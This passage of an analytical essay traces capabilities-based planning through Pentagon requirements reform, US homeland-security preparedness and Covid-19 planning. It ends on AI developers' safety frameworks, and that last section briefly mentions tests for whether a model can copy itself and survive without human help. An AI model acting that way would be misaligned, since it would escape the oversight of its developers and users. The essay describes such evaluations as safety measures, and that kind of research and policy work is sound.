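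Nobody used a scorecard to make these decisions. Successive secretaries of defense could see that the United States had almost no forces able to reach the Gulf quickly and that a large improvement would cost relatively little. Davis thought a formal comparison might have done harm, because model runs could show NATO losing a war in central Europe if two or three US divisions prepared for the Gulf instead. The secretary's office heard such claims but thought that NATO had the equivalent of about 40 divisions while the Gulf had almost nothing.

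## Capabilities-based planning in Pentagon practice, 2003 to 2026

Davis's method required someone at the top of the Pentagon to choose a few missions, compare the options for each and stay within a budget. In 2003 the department created the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) to decide which new capabilities its forces needed, but the process involved little comparison of options and was only loosely connected to the budget. Auditors criticized JCIDS for most of its existence, and the department ordered it abolished in August 2025.

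### How a proposal became a requirement

Before 2003 each military service largely wrote its own requirements, usually to counter a specific threat. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), this often produced weapons that duplicated each other, could not work together or left critical gaps. Rumsfeld complained in a 2002 memo that the system required the wrong things and missed things that forces needed. JCIDS was supposed to start from what a joint force (several services under one commander) would have to do.

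A proposal began with a sponsor, which could be a service, a defense agency or a combatant command (a headquarters that plans and runs operations, such as US Central Command). The sponsor looked for a gap between what US forces could do and what the strategy required, then wrote an "initial capabilities document" describing the gap and possible ways to fill it. An official on the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, decided how much review the proposal needed. Proposals for major weapons went through one of several specialist boards to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers from each service under the vice chairman. If the council "validated" the need, the sponsor studied alternative solutions and submitted a second document describing a particular system and how well it had to perform. The council reviewed a third document before production.

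As in Davis's method, the sponsor had to describe a function before choosing the hardware. But Davis wanted decision-makers to weigh options against each other, and the council mostly considered proposals one at a time.

The services also remained the main source of proposals. GAO examined 90 initial proposals for major programs that sponsors submitted between July 2003 and May 2008. The services sponsored 60, the combatant commands 12, the Joint Staff 8, other defense agencies 7 and the specialist boards 3. The Army and Air Force had several hundred people working on capabilities planning, while most of the boards had 12 or fewer. A single assessment could cost several million dollars and take several staff-years, so few other sponsors had the money and staff to write a proposal. Each combatant command sent the chairman an annual list of its most urgent gaps, but officials at several commands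 said these gaps rarely became JCIDS proposals unless a service with a similar need took them up.

Approval was slow. The council took an average of 319 days to validate an initial document and 242 days to validate the second. Sponsors could spend a year or more preparing a proposal first, so two years could pass between noticing a need and the council validating it. These averages are probably too low because they cover only finished reviews. Initial documents still under review had already waited an average of 433 days, and second documents 476 days.

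### Approval without priorities

The most serious finding in the 2008 audit was that, according to officials, nobody ranked proposals across different kinds of missions. Ranking took place only within each proposal, among the features of a single system. GAO looked at 203 proposals, counting both initial and second documents. The council had validated all 140 that had completed the process. Another 57 were still under review, and sponsors had let 6 lapse after the Joint Staff returned them for changes.

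A high approval rate can do harm if some needs aren't real or if no one else decides which ones to pay for. GAO found that proposals gained momentum once they were validated. Its earlier work had found that 80 percent of the programs it reviewed reached the start of full development without a prior major review. By then the sponsoring service had set aside money and built support. The number of major programs rose from 77 to 93 after JCIDS began, and the department owed far more on them than it could pay in a year.

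| Fiscal year | Annual funding for development and procurement ($ billion) | Cost remaining on major programs ($ billion) | Years of funding needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 94 | 403 | 4.3 |
| 2001 | 104 | 338 | 3.3 |
| 2002 | 111 | 367 | 3.3 |
| 2003 | 137 | 716 | 5.2 |
| 2004 | 148 | 780 | 5.3 |
| 2005 | 165 | 910 | 5.5 |
| 2006 | 157 | 998 | 6.4 |
| 2007 | 160 | 927 | 5.8 |

The first three columns are GAO's figures, and the last divides the third by the second. GAO emphasized the rise from about four years of funding to almost six, but most of that increase came in fiscal year 2003, and GAO dates the start of JCIDS to fiscal year 2004. JCIDS therefore did not create the portfolio that the Pentagon could not afford, but it failed to shrink it.

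GAO recommended that the department develop a way to rank needs. The department partly agreed but thought its existing processes were sufficient. The Defense Business Board, a panel that advised the department on management, was just as critical. Its *Capability Requirements Identification Development Process* (2008) called the process "neither effective nor adequate" for dealing with joint challenges in time.

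GAO's *DOD Weapon Systems* (2011) found that the council still did not rank requirements or check consistently for overlap between programs. The council also reviewed proposals at the wrong times. The services made the most important trade-offs among cost, schedule and performance after its first review and before its second, while they were comparing alternative solutions. At the first review there were no costs to discuss, and by the second the requirements rarely changed. Of the seven proposed programs that reached the second review in fiscal year 2010, the council considered trade-offs for four and offered advice on the objectives of two. GAO's *Defense Management* (2012) reported that the department had never fully carried out the 2008 recommendation and that the services still drove the priorities. The Joint Staff had begun comparing proposals within groups of related capabilities in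 October 2011, but it had no written criteria for deciding which needs mattered more.

Congress then tried to shorten the process by narrowing it. From November 2018, the council reviewed only requirements that affected more than one service, and each service chief approved the rest. The Joint Staff's guidance allowed 103 days for a review. GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2021) examined 12 documents and found that none had finished in that time. GAO could not tell whether the change had sped up reviews because the Joint Staff's database was unreliable. When someone opened an approved document, the database recorded that day as the approval date. It also listed an Army document as approved after about 800 days, although the Army had withdrawn it.

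The slow process had some benefits. Sponsors told GAO that comments from other offices improved their documents and that answering them was not a hindrance. Some of the delay came from the services, since the Air Force and Navy held their own internal reviews during the time counted toward the joint process.

### Two drones from one contractor

The overlap between two unmanned aircraft, the Air Force's Predator and the Army's Warrior, helps separate the faults of the planning method from those of technology and management. Although the aircraft had similar proposed capabilities, the Army awarded a separate development contract for the Warrior to the company already producing the Predator. In the 2008 audit, GAO concluded that the services had missed a chance to identify common requirements and avoid buying redundant or incompatible aircraft. The services later agreed to consider cooperating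 but struggled to settle on requirements.

This was mainly a failure of management, because no one had both the authority and the staff to make the two services share a program. Immature technology does not explain it, since one contractor was supplying both services. The planning method does not explain it well either. A capabilities-based planner would start with the function, such as watching a road for twelve hours, and would be more likely than a service planning for its own battles to ask whether one aircraft could do it for everyone.

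Under JCIDS, a review board could catch such overlaps if the services cooperated. The Navy once proposed a precision landing system for its new aircraft carriers, and the board reviewing it recognized a similar Air Force need and covered both in one proposal. But JCIDS officials told GAO that these reviews had little influence overall.

Sharing is not always the better choice. The Special Forces Command wanted the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, to be able to land on a fast Navy transport ship. The council agreed that the need was valid. Adding the feature would have required a major redesign and delayed the ship by several years, so the council approved the ship without it and asked for a study. GAO cites this decision to illustrate how limited the council's ranking was, but the decision itself seems sensible, because no one could have used the ship during the delay.

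The council reviewed 15 programs in fiscal year 2010 after their costs had grown substantially. According to GAO, the department and the council said that requirements were not the primary cause of the growth. This is weak evidence because they were partly judging their own work, but it fits another of GAO's findings that year. The services often gave the council unreliable cost estimates, which would have hurt any planning method, and in most cases had not tested how the estimates would change under different assumptions.

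### Gates, Pietrucha and Burke against the method

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan led to the first major challenge to capabilities-based planning from inside the Pentagon. Robert Gates, who succeeded Rumsfeld in 2006, wanted to plan for "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries, with real limitations". *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009), an Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial that criticized this change, reports that Gates planned to add about 20,000 soldiers to the Army, while the Air Force held back its fighter fleet and bought more drones and propeller-driven aircraft. Supporters of the ground forces argued that Rumsfeld had spent too much on advanced systems for future wars, such as the F-22, and too little on the wars US troops were already fighting.

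Gates's supporters had a strong case on speed. In 2005 the department had set up a separate process for urgent combat needs because JCIDS was too slow for them. The Army also went outside the normal rules to buy a $2 billion satellite communications network for units in Iraq and Afghanistan. GAO acknowledged that the network helped the troops but noted that the Army had bypassed the usual oversight for a program of that size.

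A current war is a poor test of a method for preparing for unknown ones. In the earlier budget example, *q* is the chance that the threat is off the list. For a war that troops are already fighting, *q* is close to zero and specialist defenses are the best purchase, but *q* is not close to zero for a war fifteen years away. The current war should come first, as in Peters's example of the homeowner whose house is on fire, but its needs don't settle how to prepare for later wars.

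The editorial made the opposite case by listing events that threat-based planners had failed to foresee: the Gulf War, Kosovo, September 11, the Iraqi insurgency and the revival of the Taliban. The last two happened after the Pentagon had adopted capabilities-based planning, so they count at least as much against that method. The editorial ultimately favored a mixture of the two methods.

It also reported that General James Mattis, then head of US Joint Forces Command, had suggested that the Pentagon might have lost public support when it stopped planning against named threats. Congress had found the two-war standard easier to check. But annual funding for developing and buying weapons rose by about two-thirds between fiscal years 2000 and 2007, so legislators were evidently willing to pay, though probably more because of the wars than the planning method.

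The best-known attack on capabilities-based planning came from Colonel Michael Pietrucha, who wrote the 2015 USNI News essay on the death of military strategy. He argued that planners cannot judge a weapon without knowing the enemy and the geography. A short-range stealth fighter would have been very useful in Europe in 1990, where NATO had plenty of hardened airfields. In the western Pacific, range and payload matter more than stealth. He considered Okinawa the only viable base for such fighters against China, and it is within reach of a huge missile force. A planner who imagines only a generic enemy with advanced air defenses would miss these differences.

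This is a sound objection to the 2001 review and to proposals that relied on a generic enemy, but it doesn't apply to Davis, whose scenario space included terrain, warning time and allies. Pietrucha's other main argument was that the method had failed to deter anyone, including al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Russia in Ukraine and China in the South China Sea, among others. But deterrence depends on much more than how the Pentagon chooses its weapons, and his list doesn't show what would have happened under a different method. Iraq threatened Kuwait in 1994 even though US planners were preparing for exactly that war.

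Pietrucha's example of good planning was AirLand Battle, a 1981 Army concept for fighting the Soviet army in central Europe. Planners studied one enemy in detail, and he credits the concept with producing the force that fought in the 1991 Gulf War. The magazine's editorial attributes part of the same victory to the F-117 stealth fighter, which it counts as a broad capability that an earlier secretary began without knowing who the enemy would be. Davis traces other parts of the victory to the transport ships and headquarters of the early 1980s. The war does not show which method is better, because planners of both kinds had prepared something useful. It does support the threat-based planners' assumption that a force built to fight a very demanding enemy can defeat a weaker one in a similar kind of war.

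Sharon Burke, a former assistant secretary of defense, offered a more cynical explanation in a 2015 column for *Foreign Policy*. As Pietrucha quotes her, "capabilities-based planning" meant that the Pentagon no longer knew who the enemy was but still wanted very large weapons programs. GAO's figures partly support her. Nearly every proposal that completed JCIDS gained approval, and the services tended to use scenarios set well in the future to argue for the "next generation" of whatever they already had. But the services had also wanted more than they could afford under the two-war standard, and the largest jump in program costs came before JCIDS started. Capabilities-based planning seems to have given the services a new justification for large programs they would have wanted anyway.

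### The CSIS reply

The 2017 CSIS commentary that called the debate false was replying to these critics. It pointed out that the wars since 2001 had ranged much more widely than the scenarios of the 1990s. The two scenarios had also been wrong about who would invade, since the United States invaded Iraq and North Korea had not invaded the South. The commentary defined threat-based planning as studying only two threats, but nobody in 2017 was proposing to go back to that.

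Pietrucha's own proposal supports this. He wanted planners to concentrate on China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, though he conceded that these four do not cover every challenge facing the United States. Davis had used fifteen scenarios. Here the two differ in how many threats to examine, as CSIS argued, but Pietrucha also wanted to study each country's politics, culture and economy in more depth than anyone could manage for a long list.

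CSIS thought the better question was how to divide money between gaps that are already evident and needs that may appear later. JCIDS was badly equipped to answer that budget question. The CSIS commentary focused on the definition of capabilities-based planning and barely covered the process of that name, so a planner could accept all of it and still approve 140 proposals out of 140.

### The return to named adversaries

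The Pentagon never entirely stopped planning against particular countries. GAO found in 2008 that the services based their proposals on official planning scenarios, and combatant commands worked from war plans for their own regions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, by 2009 the staff preparing the next Quadrennial Defense Review were relying heavily on scenarios involving specific countries.

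The 2018 National Defense Strategy made the change official policy. It put long-term competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism and also named North Korea and Iran, the other two countries on Pietrucha's list. The 2022 strategy kept the focus on named rivals, calling China the "pacing challenge" and Russia an "acute threat".

Naming the enemy addressed Pietrucha's complaint but had little visible effect on how the department chose weapons, and JCIDS continued for seven years after the 2018 strategy. Naming an enemy also does not guarantee that forces will have what they need to fight it. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats*, reported that a September 2026 update to Congress listed accomplishments but obscured depleted arsenals and a quiet retreat from the defense of Europe.

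### The abolition of JCIDS

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS in a memo of August 20, 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025). As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* put it, the order returned requirements to the services after 22 years "in the joint world". The Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a version of the memo dated November 7, sets out the details. (The department had by then begun calling itself the Department of War.)

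The oversight council remained, but it was to stop, as far as the law allowed, approving the services' documents. Instead, it would draw up an annual ranked list of "Key Operational Problems" for the joint force, based on the National Defense Strategy and other guidance. A new board under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman would take problems from the top of the list and recommend money for solutions. In exceptional cases, it could also recommend changing or ending a service's program. The money would come from a reserve withheld from the services' budgets, beginning in fiscal year 2027. A second new body would run experiments with companies and the services to see which solutions worked.

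The replacement, the Joint Force Requirements Process, took effect on January 15, 2026. *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a set of official slides on the military health research site MHSRS, calls the ranked items "Joint Operational Problems" and contrasts the old system's search for consensus with "productive adversarial debate".

The process that replaced JCIDS is in some ways closer to Davis's method than JCIDS was. Its short ranked list of operational problems resembles his handful of missions, and the reserve connects the list to a budget. The process also leans toward threat-based planning, because the problems come partly from a strategy that names adversaries. The main step backward is that each service again sets most of its own requirements, the arrangement that JCIDS was created to replace.

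In *Accelerating the Fielding of Capabilities for Combatant Commands*, a paper from the research organization MITRE, Guerrero-Cordero, Obergfell and Tran (2026) argue that commanders still depend on others to meet their joint needs and often receive solutions designed around one service. They want the department to put a combatant commander in charge of each funded problem. An official panel made a similar recommendation in 2006, proposing to replace JCIDS with a process led by the combatant commands.

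GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on December 3, 2026, compared the military services' reform plans with the practices of leading companies. New weapons were taking an average of 12 years to reach troops. The plans gave more people a say in decisions but did not give managers of related programs full authority to make trade-offs among those programs. GAO attributed this partly to the services' reluctance to give up that authority and partly to the difficulty of joining requirements, budgets and purchasing, which the department had long handled separately.

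### Which failures belong to the idea

The services dominated requirements before 2003, when they planned against specific threats, and continued to do so under JCIDS. The MITRE paper describes much the same problem under the process that replaced JCIDS. Because the problem persisted through all three systems, it probably comes from something they share. In each, the services had most of the analysts and ran the programs.

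The failure to set priorities was also mainly one of execution. Davis's definition of capabilities-based planning includes choosing within a budget, which a process that approves every proposal does not do. But the method made it easier to avoid choosing. Under the two-war standard, a budget official could ask whether a proposed weapon would help in Korea or the Persian Gulf. When planners consider a wide range of possible wars, almost any weapon is useful in some of them, so its sponsor can nearly always justify it. The method therefore needs a stronger central authority to reject proposals, and the Pentagon gave that job to boards of about a dozen people each.

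Capabilities-based planning also made it harder to tell whether the forces were adequate. In 1995 GAO could test the two-war plan by counting the Army's support units. In its audits of JCIDS, GAO mostly counted documents, approvals and days, which are weak evidence of whether US forces could carry out a mission. This weakness is avoidable, since Davis's goal of halting an army within 100 km is as easy to test as any war plan. JCIDS required measurable performance targets, but they applied to individual weapons.

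## Civil emergency planning between scenario lists and all-hazards capacity, 2003 to 2026

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took up capabilities-based planning at about the time the Pentagon created JCIDS. In December 2003 President George W. Bush ordered the new department to set a national preparedness goal, with measurable targets that balanced terrorism against natural disasters and large accidents. DHS had much less control than the Pentagon over the forces it was planning for, because most firefighters, police officers and paramedics work for state and local governments. It could influence them mainly through grants and guidance.

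The method came from defense. *Capabilities-based Planning* (Caudle, 2006) describes a generic version from a program that Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share. The process starts with government guidance, identifies gaps in capability, explores options and ends with an affordable investment plan. DHS completed the early steps quickly but had great trouble with the investment plan.

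### From 15 scenarios to 37 capabilities

The Homeland Security Council, a White House body, wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios. Twelve were terrorist attacks, including a nuclear bomb, an anthrax release, a nerve gas attack and a cyberattack. The other three were a major earthquake, a major hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) describes how the Department of Homeland Security used its scenarios to draw up a list of capabilities. Its staff listed the tasks that each scenario would require and merged the duplicates, which left more than 1,600. Working with state and local officials, they selected about 300 critical tasks, such as those needed to save lives or prevent major damage, and grouped them under 36 capabilities. For the pandemic scenario, the critical tasks included coordinating medical services, giving immunizations and controlling the release of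 public information. By the time the department published the full *Target Capabilities List* in September 2007, there were nearly 4,800 tasks and 37 capabilities.

Many entries included performance measures. Officials were to evacuate everyone within 72 hours of the order if there was advance warning, and to notify the affected population within 15 minutes if people had to shelter in place.

The council left out events it thought responders already handled well, including floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster. It also left out events that needed only some of the capabilities required by a scenario already on the list. This second exclusion relies on the same "lesser included case" assumption that the Pentagon used. The assumption is safer for listing functions than for sizing a force, because a hurricane plan will include nearly everything that a small flood requires.

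DHS used so many terrorism scenarios because the country had less experience of terrorist attacks than of natural disasters, and planners needed more imagined cases to make up for it. It did not rank any of the 15 scenarios by risk because the probability of an attack was so uncertain that officials chose to look only at consequences. Some state and local officials questioned whether the scenarios were plausible enough to plan from. DHS replied that it had never meant them as predictions.

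This is a fair defense of using the scenarios to identify functions, but unranked scenarios can't show how much of each function to buy. GAO warned in 2005 that it was unclear how DHS would prioritize the gaps it found.

### How far the terrorism scenarios biased the list

Mengesha and colleagues cite the scenarios as a warning for AI planners, arguing that the 12 terrorist attacks among them skewed the resulting capabilities toward terrorism. GAO had sorted the original 36 capabilities by hazard, and its results suggest a milder bias.

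| Area | Capabilities for all hazards | Capabilities for terrorism only |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all areas | 2 | 0 |
| Prevention | 0 | 5 |
| Protection | 4 | 1 |
| Response | 21 | 0 |
| Recovery | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 6 |

Terrorist attacks made up 80 percent of the scenarios, but only a sixth of the capabilities applied only to terrorism. DHS estimated that about 80 percent of the tasks would be necessary whatever the scenario. One expert told the auditors that responders at the Pentagon on September 11, 2001, had in effect handled a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd, all of which they might face without a terrorist attack. This overlap is good evidence for the central idea of all-hazards planning, at least for what happens after an event begins. It is weaker evidence about how much capacity is needed, since a large attack could require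 many of these functions at once and far more people for each.

The bias is clearest in prevention, where all five capabilities dealt with finding and stopping attackers. GAO explained that nobody knows how to prevent a hurricane. But people can prevent much of the damage by changing building codes or keeping houses out of flood zones. DHS put this work mostly under critical infrastructure protection, which it defined as protection against terrorist attack.

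The budget was weighted toward terrorism much more than the list was. For fiscal year 2005, Congress gave almost $2.4 billion to three terrorism-focused grant programs and about $960 million to all-hazards programs. The largest terrorism program had grown from about $109 million in 2001 to almost $1.1 billion, and another from about $21 million to $885 million.

The scenarios can't explain that growth, because Congress had approved the money before DHS published its interim preparedness goal in March 2005, and the laws behind the three programs already named terrorism as the programs' purpose. Both the grants and the scenarios probably reflected the priorities of the years after September 11, so changing the scenarios alone would have done little to change the spending.

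Local officials found ways around the restrictions, so a town could build some general capacity with money meant for a specific threat. In a non-representative set of interviews with 69 local departments and other first responders, 31 of the 39 that answered the question disagreed that DHS training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards. Many tried to buy equipment useful for both terrorism and ordinary emergencies. One official wanted to keep it from "rotting on the shelf", and others said crews stay skilled with equipment they use every day.

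### How DHS set a target for hospital beds

Medical surge, the ability to treat far more patients than usual, is one of the 37 capabilities. The working group that set its target considered several scenarios but took its main numbers from the influenza pandemic scenario. In the worst case, 733,000 people would be in the hospital on a single day. The planners assumed a fifth of them would be critically ill and need ventilators. They applied staffing ratios, such as one nurse for every two critical patients and one for every twenty others.

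| Patients | Number | Doctors | Nurses | Respiratory therapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 146,600 | 14,660 | 73,300 | 29,320 |
| Other | 586,400 | 14,660 | 29,320 | none listed |
| Total | 733,000 | 29,320 | 102,620 | 29,320 |

The target was enough extra capacity to treat 500 infectious patients per million residents. Smaller targets of 50 per million covered poisoning, burns and other injuries, and radiation sickness. A city of two million would thus need 1,000 extra beds for infectious patients, and an inspector could count them.

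The origin of the figure of 500 beds per million people is less clear. In a country of 300 million, it equals 150,000 beds, about a fifth of what the scenario required. The Department of Homeland Security printed the two figures side by side without a calculation connecting them. Part of the difference may be existing beds that the planners expected hospitals to free by discharging everyone except the critically ill. The 150,000 is also close to the number of critical patients, but the department did not give that as the reason.

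Other capabilities had their own scenarios. For mass prophylaxis (giving preventive drugs to a whole population), planners assumed an anthrax attack that exposed two million people in one metropolitan area, and they aimed to give everyone at risk a first dose within 48 hours of the decision to start. DHS had considered a wide range of events when choosing its functions, but it sized at least these two for a single demanding scenario each. Davis had objected to this kind of reliance on point scenarios.

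DHS also left out the budget constraint that Davis considered part of the method. It told the working groups not to let what they knew about current resources limit their thinking. It called the resulting targets "ideal states of preparedness" and warned that they implied no federal funding. The list described what complete preparedness might look like, but it didn't show a governor who could afford only half of the items which ones to buy.

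### Hurricane Katrina

Katrina struck Louisiana and Mississippi in August 2005, while DHS was still working on the list. It was a threat that a threat-based plan could anticipate. A major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios, and the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs noted that the storm struck when and where forecasters had predicted. The committee still found the country unprepared, after nearly four years of reorganization and billions of dollars of spending.

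In *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006), DHS Inspector General Richard Skinner put much of the blame on priorities. He wrote that preparedness for terrorism had "overshadowed that for natural hazards, both in perception and in application" (quoted in CBS News' *Terror Eclipsed Disaster Prep*). He called for urgent improvements in training, communications and coordination with state and local responders.

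The House of Representatives' report on the storm, *A Failure of Initiative*, gave more weight to the scale of the disaster. It also found that DHS was unprepared, but it found evidence that FEMA's response had in some respects been larger than ever before. On this view, the hurricane overwhelmed a federal capability that would have succeeded in a smaller disaster.

The two explanations are compatible but point to different remedies. If the main problem was the focus on terrorism, the government should have shifted money and attention toward hurricanes. If it was scale, the government needed more of the functions that hurricanes and terrorist attacks both require, such as evacuation, shelter and communications. The failures Skinner wanted to correct were also mostly in shared functions, which suggests that years of counterterrorism spending had not made the country ready for a large terrorist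 attack either. The Senate committee similarly asked how much worse the nightmare would have been after an event without warning, such as an earthquake or the release of a biological weapon.

Katrina is therefore evidence against skewing priorities and against assuming that a country has a capability because planners have listed it. It did not test the finished Target Capabilities List, because DHS did not plan to fully implement the supporting programs until 2008.

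### Measuring whether the capabilities existed

Congress responded in October 2006 with a law requiring FEMA to develop clear and quantifiable measures of preparedness. More than four years later, William Jenkins, a director at GAO, reviewed the effort for the Senate in *Measuring Disaster Preparedness* (2011). Congress had provided over $34 billion in preparedness grants from 2002 to 2010, but Jenkins reported that FEMA still lacked complete measures for the 37 capabilities and that it was unclear when it would have them.

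FEMA had created the Cost-to-Capabilities program to help officials direct grants to the capabilities that needed them, but ended it because it could not find workable measures of improvement. It also ended the Gap Analysis Program, a survey of response resources, because states sometimes lacked the staff or ability to supply accurate information. The annual State Preparedness Reports continued, but states graded themselves and could interpret the questions differently.

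Meanwhile, FEMA lowered its ambitions for the list. It had planned to set specific targets for jurisdictions of different sizes, but in November 2009 it issued a guide describing the list as a planning tool, not a set of standards or requirements. In its preparedness report, FEMA conceded that limited data had led it to focus more on programs' outputs than on their practical effects.

Some of the difficulty was that many measures for medical surge and mass prophylaxis were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a plan covered security at the sites where people would collect their drugs. A city can answer yes just by having a written plan that covers the point. Finding out whether it can treat 1,000 extra patients takes an exercise or a real disaster, both of which are expensive, and the result goes out of date as staff leave and supplies expire.

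Sharing made capabilities even harder to audit. DHS did not expect every town to own every capability, and it allowed towns to count help from their neighbors. Suppose three towns own ten ambulances each and agree to lend them to one another. Each can truthfully report access to 30 ambulances, but if an official adds up the reports, the region seems to have 90. A fire in one town could draw on all 30, while an earthquake that hits all three would leave each with its own ten. The official would need to know which towns had promised help to which others, and which disasters would strike several lenders at once. DHS planners had recognized as early as 2005 that combining data from different levels of government was a problem, and Jenkins found that FEMA had still not overcome it. The Pentagon's two-war plan had been easier to audit partly because its units belonged to one owner.

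FEMA issued the first National Preparedness Report in March 2012, but GAO found that it was still struggling to build a system to help it decide which grants mattered most. By then the government had replaced the target capabilities with a new set of "core capabilities". The *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* assigns each target capability to exactly one core capability, although a few had no clear match or could have fitted several. Changing the categories in this way makes it harder to tell whether a state has improved from one year to the next.

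### Influenza plans and Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic tested countries that had prepared for a named disease and countries that had scored well on general capacity, and Britain was in both groups. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK risk register from 2008 to 2020, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, the preparations failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease, which made the response ineffective.

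The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded more broadly in its first report, in July 2024, that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. It mainly covered how to cope with widespread illness and death, and included little on stopping the spread through mass testing, contact tracing or restrictions on movement. Officials had listed other new infectious diseases separately but expected them to cause far fewer deaths. The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios instead of a single reasonable worst case.

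"Pandemic" was at the top of the UK's list, but Covid-19 was largely off the list in the sense used in the earlier budget example. Planners had anticipated the general kind of event but were wrong about the details that determined which measures would work. Their worst case for influenza was very severe, so they had not underestimated how bad a pandemic could be.

Planning for a single scenario, pandemic influenza, produced both a specialist defense and several general ones that also applied to Covid-19. American planners in 2007 assumed that 42 million outpatients would need antiviral drugs, and drugs that work only against influenza did nothing for Covid-19 patients. But they also called for ventilators, extra nurses and overflow hospitals, and they expected masks and social distancing to be the main defense if vaccines and drugs were in short supply.

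General capacity did not guarantee a good result either. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries in areas such as disease surveillance, laboratories and emergency planning. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, but more than a million Americans later died of Covid-19.

Two countries are too few to judge an index by. A 2022 analysis of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, found no meaningful link between preparedness indexes and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people was more strongly associated with low infection rates. Ledesma and colleagues reported in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023 that countries with higher scores on the index tended to have lower excess mortality once the analysis adjusted for population age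 and unreported deaths, although the United States was still an outlier.

The difference between the two results shows how much the findings depend on the outcome researchers choose and on the quality of the death records. Neither study compares planning methods directly, because a country can acquire laboratories and emergency plans by either method. But the American case suggests that the index had the same weakness as FEMA's measures. It gave credit for having laboratories and plans, which is easier to check than whether leaders will use them and the public will cooperate.

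The UK has since added an assessment of its response capabilities to its ranking of risks. The United States began with nearly the opposite approach.

### The 2025 order to move away from all-hazards planning

On March 18, 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (White House, 2025). It directed the national security adviser to review federal policy on critical infrastructure and recommend how to "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach". The order also called for a separate review of preparedness and response policies, which was to recommend a move away from all-hazards planning. That review covered the 2011 directive on national preparedness and older rules for managing domestic emergencies.

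The order also called for a National Risk Register to quantify natural and hostile risks to the country's infrastructure. Officials were to use these figures to guide federal budget priorities and inform investment by states and private companies. Another provision described the functions around which the government organized preparedness as "overlapping and overbroad" and directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to propose changes.

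Parts of this are well supported. In 2005 nobody had ranked the 15 scenarios by risk, and GAO had urged DHS to consider the likelihood and consequences of each threat before spending money. But GAO never treated risk assessment as an alternative to all-hazards planning. After Katrina, as Jenkins recalled, it recommended an "all-hazards, risk management approach", in which planners would use risk estimates to help decide which general capabilities to buy.

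A risk register also doesn't cover unlisted events, or listed ones that arrive in an unexpected form, as Covid-19 did in the UK. Using the register to guide budgets could make this problem worse by drawing money toward the risks that are easiest to quantify.

The order did not itself repeal any of the policies it named. According to the National Association of Counties' *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness*, the order produces recommendations and does not shift responsibilities or costs to state and local governments. The National League of Cities' *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness EO Fact Sheet* (2025) gives deadlines of November 14, 2025, for the risk register and March 19, 2026, for the proposal on federal functions. Both dates have passed, but the order left the president to decide whether to act on the recommendations.

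## How AI developers built frameworks around listed threats, 2023 to 2025

AI developers wrote the first frameworks in late 2023, with no all-hazards system to replace. These frameworks named a few ways a model might cause a catastrophe and tied safeguards to tests for each. Twelve companies eventually published such frameworks, most of which covered two to four kinds of threat.

### Why the first frameworks used if-then commitments

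Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in September 2023. Anthropic took the idea of numbered safety levels from US standards for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse above what search engines and textbooks already allowed, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

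Anthropic promised that before it trained a level 3 model, it would make it unlikely that criminals could steal the model. Before deploying one, it would have experts try to get the model to help cause a catastrophe, and would release it only if they found no such risk. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause. It left level 4 undefined and promised to write the tests for it before training any level 3 model. It compared this to "building the airplane while flying it", because the higher AI levels cover systems that nobody has built, unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover existing microbes.

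OpenAI published a beta version of its framework in December 2023. It rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would keep developing it only if it scored high or below.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), whose author helped develop the idea in 2023, explains why these commitments did not depend on forecasts. People who expected dangerous models soon and people who never expected them could accept the same commitment. The first group would expect it to bring strong safeguards within a few years, while the second would expect it to require little more than testing. Developers could also avoid expensive safeguards on harmless models, and evaluators knew what to look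 for.

Companies still need forecasts to prepare. Good protection against theft can take years to build, so a company that waits to start until a model crosses the threshold will have to stop work or break its promise. The Carnegie paper describes companies predicting when they will need each safeguard and hiring staff to have it ready.

### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, sets five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it:

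- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the model to the harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for the harm.
- **Severe:** The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools available in, for example, 2021.
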